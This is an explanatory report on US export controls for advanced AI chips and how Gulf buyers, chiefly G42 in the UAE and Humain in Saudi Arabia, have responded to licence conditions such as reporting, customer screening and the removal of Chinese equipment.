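# Do Gulf and other third-country buyers accept US security conditions on AI chips?

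## How the United States attaches security conditions to AI chip exports

An AI chip is a processor built to train or run artificial intelligence models, and US companies design the most capable ones. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted where those companies may sell them, chiefly to keep them from China. Buyers elsewhere can still get the chips, but many need a US export licence, which can require them to report their chip counts to US officials, screen their customers, admit inspectors or remove Chinese equipment from their data centres. Governments and companies in the Gulf, India, Southeast Asia and Brazil have had to decide which of these conditions to accept, while US policy has changed several times since 2025.

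The office that writes and enforces the rules is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department.

### Diversion and remote access

A ban on chip sales to China can fail in two ways. In diversion, chips go to a buyer in a third country and then to someone the US government has not approved. In remote access, the chips stay where they are and a Chinese company rents them over a network.

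The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, gives the fullest official account of the security risks of exporting AI chips. BIS argued that advanced AI models could speed up military planning, support cyberattacks and make chemical or biological weapons easier to build. Training such a model takes thousands of advanced chips running for months, so controlling the chips gives some control over who can train one. BIS cited public reporting that Chinese companies had bought restricted chips through subsidiaries in countries where the exports needed no licence. It also held that some risk of theft or diversion remains even when a vetted buyer in an allied country owns the chips.

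Remote access is harder to police because no chips have to cross a border. In a November 2026 press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, Bureau of Industry and Security officials said they wanted to bring the rules on renting computing power closer to the rules on shipping chips. (Under an executive order, US agencies now write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) This matters a good deal for third-country data centres, whose owners may have bought every chip lawfully but still worry US officials because of who their customers are.

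### How a licence works

The American companies Nvidia and AMD design the chips most at issue. Contract manufacturers, mainly TSMC in Taiwan, make the chips, and other firms build them into servers. US export controls can cover chips made in Taiwan because the foreign direct product rule extends the controls to certain goods that foreign factories make with US technology.

The licence applicant is the exporter, which may be the chip designer, a server maker or a cloud company equipping its own data centre abroad. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, the exporter had to attach a purchase order, which could be conditional on the licence being granted, and state the shipment's total computing power. BIS reviews applications with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. A published review policy determines whether BIS starts with a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial or no presumption,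 which is called case-by-case review. BIS follows a presumption unless it finds a reason not to.

The exporter holds the licence, but the buyer has to meet many of its conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets such conditions even for sales to China. In January 2026 BIS moved applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar or weaker chips to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, the exporter must certify that the buyer screens its customers to prevent unauthorised remote use, list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places, and have an independent US laboratory test the chips before they leave. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies outside China, so under the written policy a Chinese firm had a better chance of a licence for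 H200s in Shanghai than in Kuala Lumpur.

BIS export controls still apply after a chip's first sale. Sending the chip to another country, or transferring it to a new owner in the same country, can require new permission from BIS.

Some buyers can avoid individual licences. A licence exception allows a whole class of sales on stated terms. A company can also apply to become a validated end user. US agencies vet it once, and exporters can then ship to it without a separate licence each time. BIS opened validated end-user status to data centres in October 2024.

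### Measuring a chip

US rules measure chips by total processing performance, or TPP. BIS defines it as:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate computations, in trillions per second. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The industry counts this as two operations, which is why the formula multiplies by 2. The speed on a data sheet usually already includes this doubling. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. If a chip handles several number formats, the highest result counts.

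Take the H200. Nvidia rates it at about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, leaving aside a shortcut called sparsity that the formula ignores. That figure is already 2 × MacTOPS, so the TPP is 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800. At 8 bits the chip runs twice as fast on numbers half as long, and the answer comes out the same. The strictest controls on data-centre chips begin at a TPP of 4,800, so the H200 is more than three times over the line. (BIS also catches chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if they pack enough of it into each square millimetre.)

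TPP adds up across chips, which lets officials write quotas for a company or a whole country in the same unit.

### Why the Gulf needed licences and India did not

US export rules sort countries into lettered groups, and a country can belong to more than one. Group A covers partners, and those in A:5 get the most favourable treatment. Group B is a broad middle category. Group D covers countries of concern under numbered headings, including D:1 for national security, D:4 for missile technology and D:5 for arms embargoes. China is in D:5.

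The October 2022 controls were aimed at China. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended them to the other countries in country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except those also in A:5 or A:6. The extension covered the Gulf states because of D:4, a list drawn up for missile technology that included the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) also lists Bahrain among the affected countries.

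India had been in A:5 since 2018. Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil were in none of the three D groups. Companies in all six countries could therefore buy chips without a licence when a company in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh needed a licence for the same chips. Vietnam was one of the exceptions in Southeast Asia because it was in D:1.

Under one part of the 2023 controls, a company needs a licence wherever it operates if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. BIS restated this in guidance of 31 May 2026, and Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) advised exporters to trace their customers' ultimate ownership. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia therefore needed a licence to buy chips, but a Malaysian-owned company there did not. If the Malaysian-owned company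 bought the chips and rented them to the subsidiary, no country-based licence requirement applied to the purchase.

A country's group has since become a less reliable guide to whether chip exports there need a licence. In July 2026 BIS moved the UAE into Country Group A:5 but, under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, continued to require licences for chip exports to companies there that it had not approved by name.

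### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Earlier controls had depended mostly on who was buying, because officials thought even a few chips could help a hostile military. The new rule also regulated how many chips other buyers could have.

The AI diffusion rule sorted countries into three tiers. Buyers in eighteen allies, including Japan, Britain, Germany and Taiwan, could generally buy chips without a licence once they had certified that they would follow certain terms. The bottom tier, made up of Macau and the D:5 countries, remained under the existing near-ban. The middle tier covered everyone else, about 120 countries according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. It included the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia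 and Brazil. The rule tightened controls on India, Brazil and the four Southeast Asian states, which had not needed a licence before.

A buyer in the middle tier had several routes to chips, each with a ceiling. The H200 equivalents below are BIS's limits divided by a TPP of 15,800 per chip. Newer chips have a higher TPP, so the same ceiling would have covered fewer of them.

| Route | Limit in TPP | Approximate number of H200s |
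|---|---|---|
| Small orders, with notice to BIS | 26.9 million per buyer per year | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences | 790 million per country for 2025–2027 | 50,000 |
| Ordinary licences, after security assurances from the buyer's government | up to 1.58 billion per country | 100,000 |
| National validated end user | 633 million per company per country in early 2025, rising to 5.064 billion in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |

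Once a country had used up its quota, BIS would refuse further licences. Validated companies' chips did not count against the quota, and by 2027 one such company could have held more than six times its country's basic allowance. BIS wrote that the country limits would encourage companies to meet the conditions for validation. Even validated companies would have trailed the leaders, because BIS set their ceilings about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need.

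A validated company had to report the chips at each facility twice a year, including any that had broken, moved or been resold. It had to keep records for five years and let BIS audit its records and buildings. National applicants also had to provide a list of current and potential customers. Every validated company had to show that it no longer depended on advanced chips or advanced networking equipment from Chinese firms, and to report any joint ventures with them. Staff who had worked for the Chinese government or military could not have unescorted access. The physical security rules included round-the-clock guards (or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response) and server rooms without windows.

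A national validated end user also needed its government to have an arrangement with the United States. If either government ended the arrangement, the company could lose its status even if it had done nothing wrong.

Companies from the first tier could build data centres around the world under a separate status. They could place no more than 25 per cent of their AI computing power outside the allied countries, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside that group. US companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. A middle-tier government could therefore get a large cluster by hosting one that an American company owned.

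### Withdrawal and what replaced it

Companies were due to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 May 2025. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would issue a replacement later, according to an update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Industry and several US partners had protested against the rule. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists separate guidance documents that BIS issued the same day on the use of chips to train AI models, preventing diversion, and the legal risks around China's own advanced chips.

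The older country-group controls remained in force. Kirkland & Ellis (2025) described a licensing policy of presumptive approval except in cases marked for denial, and said it was unclear when the promised replacement would come or whether it would require more. No general replacement appeared for 18 months. The Trump administration instead negotiated country by country, starting in the Gulf with a technology agreement with the UAE in May 2025.

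Bilateral deals make buyers' behaviour harder to judge because the terms may be only partly public and may differ even between neighbouring countries. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, anyone could have read the conditions and compared a company's conduct with them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally removed the rule on 19 November 2026 through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The same document imposed new licence requirements on Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and on data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule and an exception for companies that manufacture the chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The public can comment until 19 January 2027, so the details could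 still change.

### Kinds of condition, from least to most intrusive

The quotas are gone, but most of the conditions remain in some form. Some burden buyers much more than others.

Written assurances are the least demanding condition. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a buyer in an allied country would have signed a one-time certificate promising not to pass the chips to companies from outside the allied group or rent them to such companies for training the largest models. Signing would have disclosed nothing about the buyer's business and changed little about how it ran, unless the buyer had planned to do those things. Reporting is more demanding because the buyer must supply figures, such as the twice-yearly chip count, that US officials can compare with sales records.

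Customer screening costs a data centre money because it has to find out who really owns its clients, perhaps tell a foreign government their names, and turn some of them away. Physical inspection requires the host government's consent as well as the company's, because US officials have no authority of their own on foreign soil. BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE who works with the local authorities, which is one way to arrange inspections.

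Removing Chinese equipment is expensive and hard to undo, and it damages relations with a supplier the buyer may want to return to if US policy changes again. A buyer that has actually removed the equipment has given up part of its fallback, which is unusually good evidence of commitment.

US operation or ownership removes all local control over decisions about the chips. In the July 2026 rule for the UAE, BIS approved two Emirati AI companies to receive chips without a licence but gave them until 6 April 2027 to become US companies. If they miss the date, they must apply again to keep the approval.

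The strictest conditions are checks built into the chip. The AI Diffusion Rule had an earlier, milder requirement that national applicants explain how they could verify that their chips were still in the approved country, for instance by timing signals to nearby secure servers. The buyer would have run that check itself, whereas a check inside the chip could keep working whether or not the buyer cooperated.

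This order is rough, and the last place, for location checks, is the most debatable. A location signal reveals much less than a customer list, and many buyers would probably accept it over removing a network. It ranks last because a buyer can stop sending reports or turn away an inspector, but may have no way to withdraw from a check in the hardware once it has paid for the chips.

### Judging a buyer's response

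Buyers' responses fall roughly into five kinds.

| Response | Evidence that would place a buyer there |
|---|---|
| Accepts and complies | Inspections passed, US approvals renewed or enlarged after review, customers turned away, Chinese equipment actually removed |
| Accepts on paper | A signed agreement or certificate, with no sign that anyone has checked performance, or with signs of breach |
| Accepts in part, with a stated limit | Compliance with some terms, and a named term that the government or company will not take |
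| Hedges | US chips arriving on US terms while the buyer also pays for a supply that could replace them |
| Refuses | Chips turned down, an application abandoned over its terms, or a local law that forbids compliance |

A company can comply fully with US conditions and still hedge. It may pass every audit of its US chips while keeping a cluster of Chinese chips in another building, so a good compliance record does not show whether it is hedging. A second supply counts as a hedge only if it is beyond the reach of US rules. Buying from AMD as well as Nvidia protects a company against shortages and high prices, but BIS controls exports of both companies' chips. A few Chinese servers on trial are weak evidence of hedging, at least until the buyer uses them for real work.

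Public statements are poor evidence of whether a government accepts US conditions. A minister who talks about chips may be addressing US officials, Chinese investors and voters at home in the same speech, and risks little by promising cooperation or defending sovereignty. A pledge made while a licence application is pending is also partly an attempt to win approval. Outsiders can rarely check such claims against the licence, because US law generally keeps licensing files confidential. Stated refusals call for the same caution, since a government may denounce a condition while its companies quietly meet it.

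Better evidence that a buyer accepts the conditions comes from acts that require some sacrifice from the buyer, such as a cancelled Chinese contract, a prosecution for smuggling or a change of ownership, and from decisions by BIS, which sees files that nobody else does. BIS approvals still need some discounting because they can also reward investment or military help, both of which the UAE rule cites. A clean record is weak evidence where nobody has inspected.

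## The United Arab Emirates: G42, the 2025 agreement and the 2026 approved-company list

G42, an AI conglomerate in Abu Dhabi, had the biggest plans for AI chips of the Emirati companies that needed US licences. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, and the state fund Mubadala owns a stake. G42's subsidiary Core42 runs its cloud services and AI data centres. Because Sheikh Tahnoon holds senior positions in both G42 and the government, it is hard to separate the company's response to US conditions from the government's.

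### Breaking with Chinese suppliers

G42 made its biggest concession before the Trump administration took office. The Biden administration had flagged the company as a security risk because of its ties to Chinese companies and government agencies. Confino (2023), in *‘We cannot work with both sides’*, relayed a Financial Times report that G42 would cut off its Chinese hardware suppliers.

By February 2024, G42 was also saying that it no longer needed a physical presence in China, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024). A prominent US lawmaker had urged the Commerce Department to consider trade restrictions on G42 after the New York Times published allegations about its Chinese ties. G42 denied the report and said that its strategy since 2022 had been to align with American partners and not engage with Chinese companies. That is slightly at odds with a break from Chinese suppliers announced in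 late 2023, although a company can take a year or more to replace working equipment.

In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The companies said a binding agreement backed the deal and gave the American and Emirati governments assurances about security. The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* reports that G42 removed Huawei equipment to get the investment. G42 also obtained licences for Nvidia chips under the Biden administration because of its security measures, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025).

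Of these steps, the removal of Huawei equipment is the best evidence that G42 meant what it said. The Microsoft assurances are harder to assess. They gave Microsoft a reason to watch G42 closely, since it would have had to answer to US officials if chips went missing. But Microsoft had also invested $1.5 billion in G42, which gave it a financial reason to vouch for the company.

### The May 2025 agreement

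When Sheikh Tahnoon visited Washington in March 2025, the UAE pledged to spend $1.4 trillion on American technology, energy and infrastructure, which helped its case for more chips, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025). David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, gave a different reason for selling after he met the sheikh. He wrote that American companies still had the best technology but China was catching up fast, and that the country quickest to build a network of partners would win.

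The US and the UAE announced their technology agreement in May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi. It centred on a campus of AI data centres with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. OpenAI is a partner in Stargate UAE, one part of the campus.

The chip volumes come from press reports. Fortune described talks over more than a million leading Nvidia chips in total. Middle East AI News' *US approves up to 70,000 advanced AI chips for G42, HUMAIN* links to its own earlier story about a quota of 500,000 a year. Most would have gone to American companies operating in the UAE. G42 had sought 100,000 a year, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026).

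In return, according to the White House, the UAE promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE, and to bring its national security regulations closer to US rules, with strong protections against diversion. Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, later said in the company statement *G42 receives US approval for advanced AI chip exports* that G42 would continue to match in the United States what it built in the UAE. Outsiders can eventually count data centres in Texas or New York, but the safeguards are much harder for them to assess because neither government set out in public what G42 would have to report or whom it would have to turn away.

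### Licences for American companies first

The chips were slow to come. The older licence requirement for the UAE still applied after BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule.

In October 2025 the US government approved chip exports to the UAE, but only for American companies, including Oracle. The UAE had first agreed to make reciprocal investments of an undisclosed amount, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Semafor. G42's own applications remained pending. A G42 spokesperson responded that the company had built its security "to meet and exceed license conditions".

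This episode counts against the view that G42 gained access to chips by accepting monitoring. Its safeguards had been good enough for a licence under Biden. According to Semafor, they already met industry standards, so the company had few improvements left to offer, yet US officials still favoured American operators who would run the same chips in the same country. Perhaps the officials thought an Emirati owner too risky whatever its safeguards, in which case better monitoring would not have helped much.

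There are also more ordinary explanations for the delay. Rachel Ziemba, a risk analyst quoted by Semafor, thought the administration might lack the staff time. Just Security describes disputes between US agencies, with the State Department hinting at concerns over sensitive technology and the Commerce Department pressing the UAE to fulfill its investment pledges.

While it waited, G42 sought chips from AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm as well as Nvidia, according to a Semafor report cited in Reuters' *Abu Dhabi-backed G42 aims to diversify chip suppliers for AI campus* (2025). All three alternative suppliers are American, so buying from them would not have protected G42 against a refusal by BIS. G42 was also negotiating with Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, xAI and Google to become tenants of the campus, and the talks with Google were the furthest along.

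### The November 2025 approval

On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. In its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the department made both approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which it did not publish. It added that BIS "is engaging" with the companies about the requirements and would monitor compliance, which suggests that officials were still working out some of the details when they announced the approvals.

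*Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, cites the announcement as an example of conditions like those in the AI Diffusion Rule continuing in individual deals. That is a reasonable guess about the terms. G42 probably has to report where its chips are and screen the customers who use them, since BIS has asked for similar things elsewhere. Nobody outside the two governments and the companies knows how often G42 must report or what happens if it misses a deadline.

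The size of the approval is easier to judge. Just Security estimates that 35,000 of these chips would fill a data centre of about 100 megawatts:

100 megawatts ÷ 35,000 chips ≈ 2.9 kilowatts per chip

That figure has to cover cooling and networking as well as the chip. The planned campus is 5,000 megawatts, so the approved chips would fill 2 per cent of it. At the same power per chip, the whole campus would hold about 1.75 million chips, and filling it at the reported quota of 500,000 a year would take three and a half years. These figures are rough because later chips will draw different amounts of power. The approval covered about a third of the chips G42 had wanted for a single year.

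It was generous, though, by the standards of the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule. Nvidia rates a GB300 at about 15,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 60,000 per chip and 2.1 billion for 35,000 chips. That is more than the rule's highest ordinary quota for the whole UAE over three years (1.58 billion), but less than half of the roughly 5 billion that G42 could have built up by 2027 as a national validated end user, under published conditions.

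Delivery took time as well. Before July 2026 only a "first batch" of unstated size had reached G42, according to Just Security.

### What the Regulated Technology Environment does

G42 says it protects American chips through its Regulated Technology Environment (RTE), a set of physical, staffing and software controls around the data centres that hold them. In its statement on the November approval, carried in AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, G42 said that the RTE had been approved under Commerce Department and BIS guidelines and would govern the new chips.

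According to Semafor, G42 equipped its UAE data centres only with hardware made in Western countries, to avoid a Chinese back door. The computing equipment is physically separate from the security cameras and cooling systems, which makes it harder for an attacker who gets into a cooling system to reach the servers. The computing equipment also uses encryption that meets FIPS 140-2, a US government standard.

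G42 also screens customers, staff and visitors, and bars Chinese nationals from working at the sites. It controls who can enter the rooms and who can log in to the systems. G42 says these controls follow the principles of NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security measures for information systems.

Once a customer's work is running, G42 logs activity and monitors it in real time for anything unusual. A jump in computing load, for example, may mean that a customer is training a model large enough to raise security concerns. But this monitoring can't reveal who the customer is really working for. If a Chinese company rented capacity through a front company and ran ordinary-sized jobs, the load would look normal, and G42 would have to catch the company during screening.

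In February 2026, G42 announced a further layer of controls, the Assurance Compute Framework. It is meant to verify where each regulated chip is and who physically controls it, and to provide continuous information about authorised use, with channels to the regulators. G42 also intends to track the use of its clusters cryptographically at the "token level", but does not explain whether a token here is a piece of text that a model processes or a digital credential. The Next Web describes G42 as having built US-specified monitoring into its data centres that month, but G42 itself announced that it intends to develop and implement the framework. BTW Media's *G42 and the Proof Burden of Sovereign AI Workloads* treats all of these controls, including the RTE, as commitments described by the company until there is evidence of how they work in practice.

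BIS has said that it monitors compliance, and it has an export control officer in the UAE. Most of the other public evidence comes from people close to the project. *Verifying the Stack* (2026), by the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, says that the US government has validated the RTE and that BIS has referred to G42's framework as a model for future licence conditions. The firm discloses that its team helped to design and implement the RTE while working elsewhere. Core42's security chief, Alex Trafton, led the RTE's implementation, and his conference biography (AI Infra Summit, *Alex Trafton*) says that the US State Department called it "the gold standard".

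These people know the system, and their account may be accurate. A useful way to test it is to consider the four risks that Alvarez & Marsal argues a large licensed data centre has to manage: who gets access, whether hardware is diverted, what customers use the chips for, and whether anyone independent verifies the answers. G42 has described controls for the first three. For the fourth, Alvarez & Marsal recommends an outside body with the access and expertise to check continuously. The firm does this itself for a Saudi university's supercomputer, with Commerce Department approval, but it names no such checker for G42. Neither G42 nor BIS has published an audit of the RTE.

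### The July 2026 rule

BIS changed its export controls on the UAE on 10 July 2026 with a rule that took effect the same day. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026), a Reuters report, described the rule as a loosening of controls. That is true for most goods, but the treatment of AI chips is more complicated.

According to the Federal Register, BIS moved the UAE into Country Group A:5 and removed it from D:4 and D:3, which covers chemical and biological weapons. BIS formally required a licence for the most advanced chips everywhere, but had enforced this across the UAE only because the country was in D:4. The move alone would have opened the chip trade to nearly every Emirati buyer, so BIS kept the licence requirement by naming the UAE specifically and published a list of exceptions.

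| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced chips without a licence? | Other sensitive goods under a licence exception? | Approval ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | No date set |
| G42 and Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | No date set |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company | No, but BIS intends to review its applications favourably | No | Not applicable |
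| Other companies | No, unless BIS adds them | No, unless BIS adds them | Not applicable |

The licence exception in the third column, Strategic Trade Authorization, covers goods such as thermal imaging cameras, which the American companies can now import to guard their data centres. G42 and Core42 did not get the exception, and they cannot use the entry for government agencies either, because BIS excluded state-owned corporations and government contractors from that entry.

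A shipment is exempt from the licence requirement only if its final recipient and all its end users are on the list. This stops G42 from passing chips to an unlisted Emirati company. It probably does less to restrict customers who rent the chips over a network, because US export rules have long treated rented computing power as a service, not as an export of the chip.

Other companies can ask to join the list. The Secretary of Commerce must decide within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The Departments of Defense and Energy, which normally help review chip licences, have no stated role.

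Just Security argues that the rule gives G42 nearly unrestricted access to American AI technology and drops the security conditions attached to earlier shipments. The rule's text supports much of this. BIS set no limit on how many chips G42 and Core42 can receive, attached no reporting or customer-screening terms to their entries, and never mentioned the RTE. Its general restrictions on dangerous end uses and particular end users still apply to listed companies, and G42 is probably still bound by the conditions on chips it had already received under licence. But the rule does not require G42 to keep the RTE running for new chips.

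Just Security worries most about remote access, because licences had limited Chinese customers' use of Emirati data centres and G42 no longer needed licences. The November 2026 rule on remote access may have closed part of that gap. Combs (2026), in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, reported that in July Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some commentary on the earlier export rule "inaccurate" and expected the change to improve security. He could be right if G42 keeps applying the RTE voluntarily, and the expiry date gives it a reason to.

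### Becoming an American company

G42's and Core42's approval lasts 270 days. Under a note to the list, it expires automatically on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. The two must become US companies by then to keep the approval without reapplying.

BIS did not define "US company". The phrase could mean incorporation in Delaware, a headquarters in the United States or majority American ownership, and Emirati owners would give up very different amounts of control under each. According to Just Security, Emirati officials have reportedly promised the most demanding of these, majority American ownership of G42.

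G42 has since looked for investors. On 15 July the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan, in *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026), relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company was considering selling some of its shares to American investors. The Next Web relayed a Bloomberg report of exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies to keep G42's access to chips after April 2027. In September Al Bayan, in *«جي 42» تدرس جمع مليارات الدولارات* (2026), cited Bloomberg on exploratory talks to raise billions of dollars. None of the three reports describes a signed sale. Selling a minority stake for billions would raise money but would not necessarily make G42 an American company.

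Selling control of G42 would be by far the largest concession in this case, and it would undo part of what the company set out to build. Semafor traces G42's secure data centres to Emirati unease about the Cloud Act, a 2018 US law that requires American technology companies to hand over customer data in criminal investigations even when they store it abroad. The UAE saw that law, and similar Chinese ones, as a threat to its control over its own data. If G42 became an American company, it would probably come under the Cloud Act itself.

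The deadline is less strict than it appears, because G42 can reapply and get an answer within 30 days. If BIS renews the approval without any change of ownership, the demand will have proved negotiable. As of early December 2026, four months remained before the deadline.

### Why the US government relaxed its controls

The evidence partly supports the simplest account, that G42 accepted monitoring and the US government rewarded it with chips. G42 gave up its Chinese suppliers, obtained licences, accepted further conditions in November 2025 and was then put on a list of companies that no longer had to apply for licences. Trafton's biography makes the stronger claim that the RTE underpinned both the 2025 partnership and the 2026 rule.

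The sequence of events doesn't fit that account very well. G42's safeguards were in place in October 2025, when US officials left it out. Six weeks later it got exactly as many chips as Humain, so its longer record of security work did not get it more chips. In July 2026 BIS let the Emirati armed forces receive chips without a licence or any published monitoring. US officials seem to have expected monitoring from commercial buyers in 2025, but it was never enough by itself, and by mid-2026 BIS did not require it of every buyer.

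Investment is a better-supported explanation, and the only one for which reports describe US officials making chip approvals wait for a specific Emirati payment or pledge. The October licences came after the UAE had agreed to reciprocal spending, and Commerce Department officials reportedly withheld approvals while they pressed for money already promised. In the July rule, BIS cited Emirati direct investment in the United States, which it valued at over $1 trillion, but did not say how much the UAE had spent.

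The war with Iran explains the timing of the July rule but not any earlier decisions, because the American and Israeli strikes began in February 2026. BIS wrote that the UAE had played "a key role" in the operation and listed decades of joint work against Iran and its allies. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* presents chip access as a reward for that help. The war also plausibly explains why the UAE gained expanded access and Saudi Arabia did not, eight months after the two had received identical approvals.

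Four days before President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, officials and entities linked to the UAE paid half a billion dollars for almost half of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company founded by the Trump family and the family of his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff. Sheikh Tahnoon backed the investment. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale* counts at least ten later policy actions by the administration that benefited the UAE. CNBC reported in *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) that MGX had used World Liberty's digital currency for a $2 billion investment in the crypto exchange Binance, and that Senator Elizabeth Warren wanted the Commerce Secretary to testify about the export rule. The White House has denied any conflict of interest.

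The Senate report is partisan, and a favourable decision after a payment does not prove an exchange. Here too, the delays are evidence against a simple trade, because G42 waited ten months after the purchase for its first approval under Trump. Still, it is odd that BIS used the July rule to promise favourable treatment to one named investment company, MGX, and gave no reason specific to it. Until BIS explains why, the UAE's access will probably remain under suspicion, which could make the rule an easy target for a later administration.

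Sacks's argument about competing with China explains why the administration wanted to sell to the Gulf, but not why G42 had to wait or why the UAE later got better terms than its neighbours. Most likely, security work made G42 eligible, while investment and then the war determined how much it got and when. A smaller buyer that copied the RTE but had no trillion-dollar pledge or military role might get much less.

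### Remaining Chinese ties and other options

US concerns about China continued after G42 changed suppliers. Just Security suggests that the State Department's hesitation in 2025 may have reflected reports of ties between G42 and Huawei. Members of Congress also repeated US intelligence agencies' warnings about the UAE's wider relationship with China, and Just Security found no visible Emirati concession on that relationship in the July deal. G42 has denied the earlier allegations and described its controls, but it can give assurances only about its own data centres, not about the rest of the country.

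G42 also has computing sites outside the UAE, most of them in the United States. Core42 runs a cluster of AMD chips in Buffalo, New York, that ranked 20th on the November 2025 list of the world's fastest supercomputers, according to Alvarez & Marsal. Chips there need no export licence. G42 has other sites in California, Minnesota, Texas and France. The US sites give G42 computing power when BIS is slow to approve exports, but they also put more of its equipment under American law.

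The war has made such sites more attractive. Iranian drones and missiles hit data centres in the UAE and Bahrain, and Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened the Stargate campus in a video. Amazon's servers in both countries went offline in early March 2026 and were still offline when Just Security published its analysis in July. The analysis assumed a six-month construction delay, a 10 per cent rise in building costs other than computing equipment, and war insurance at 0.5 per cent of capital spending a year. Under those assumptions, a data centre in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States. Satellite images suggested that work on Stargate was continuing anyway.

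MGX has put more money into a data centre near Paris built around the French AI company Mistral. Just Security interprets this as a sign of interest in keeping options outside the American and Chinese systems. The project does little to reduce reliance on American hardware, because Nvidia is a partner. There is no good public evidence that G42 has kept or rebuilt its own Chinese supply. Other Emirati companies can use Chinese suppliers more easily, because Huawei's cloud business began offering AI models as a service in the UAE in April 2026.

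## Saudi Arabia: Humain's chip approvals and the kingdom's Chinese suppliers

Saudi Arabia received the same chip approval as the UAE in November 2025. The approval went to Humain, a company the kingdom had launched only that May, in the week President Trump visited Riyadh. Humain builds data centres, rents out computing power and develops Arabic AI models. According to the Milken Institute, the Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, owns the company and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs it. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) adds that the state oil company, Aramco, has a 49 per cent stake, though other recent accounts mention only the fund. The state controls Humain in either case, and the crown prince, who is also prime minister, heads both the company and the government that negotiates with the United States over its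 chips.

### What Humain announced in 2025

Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, came from Aramco's digital subsidiary. At the launch he hoped to build 1.9 gigawatts of data centres by 2030, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. NVIDIA announced that Humain would build up to 500 megawatts over five years with several hundred thousand NVIDIA chips, beginning with 18,000. AMD agreed to a $10 billion programme for another 500 megawatts, according to Fortune (2025). In October Qualcomm added a plan for 200 megawatts of its own equipment from 2026, according to its law firm, Covington (2025). This equipment is for inference, which means running models that have already been trained.

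An older licence requirement still applied to chip exports to Saudi Arabia at the time of the May deals. SiliconANGLE was therefore premature in attributing the deals to the Trump administration lifting its restrictions on those exports. Amin was more careful, saying in August 2025 that Humain's supply depended on "the governance and the protocols" and on US approval, according to Capacity's *How Humain plans to use US chips* (2025).

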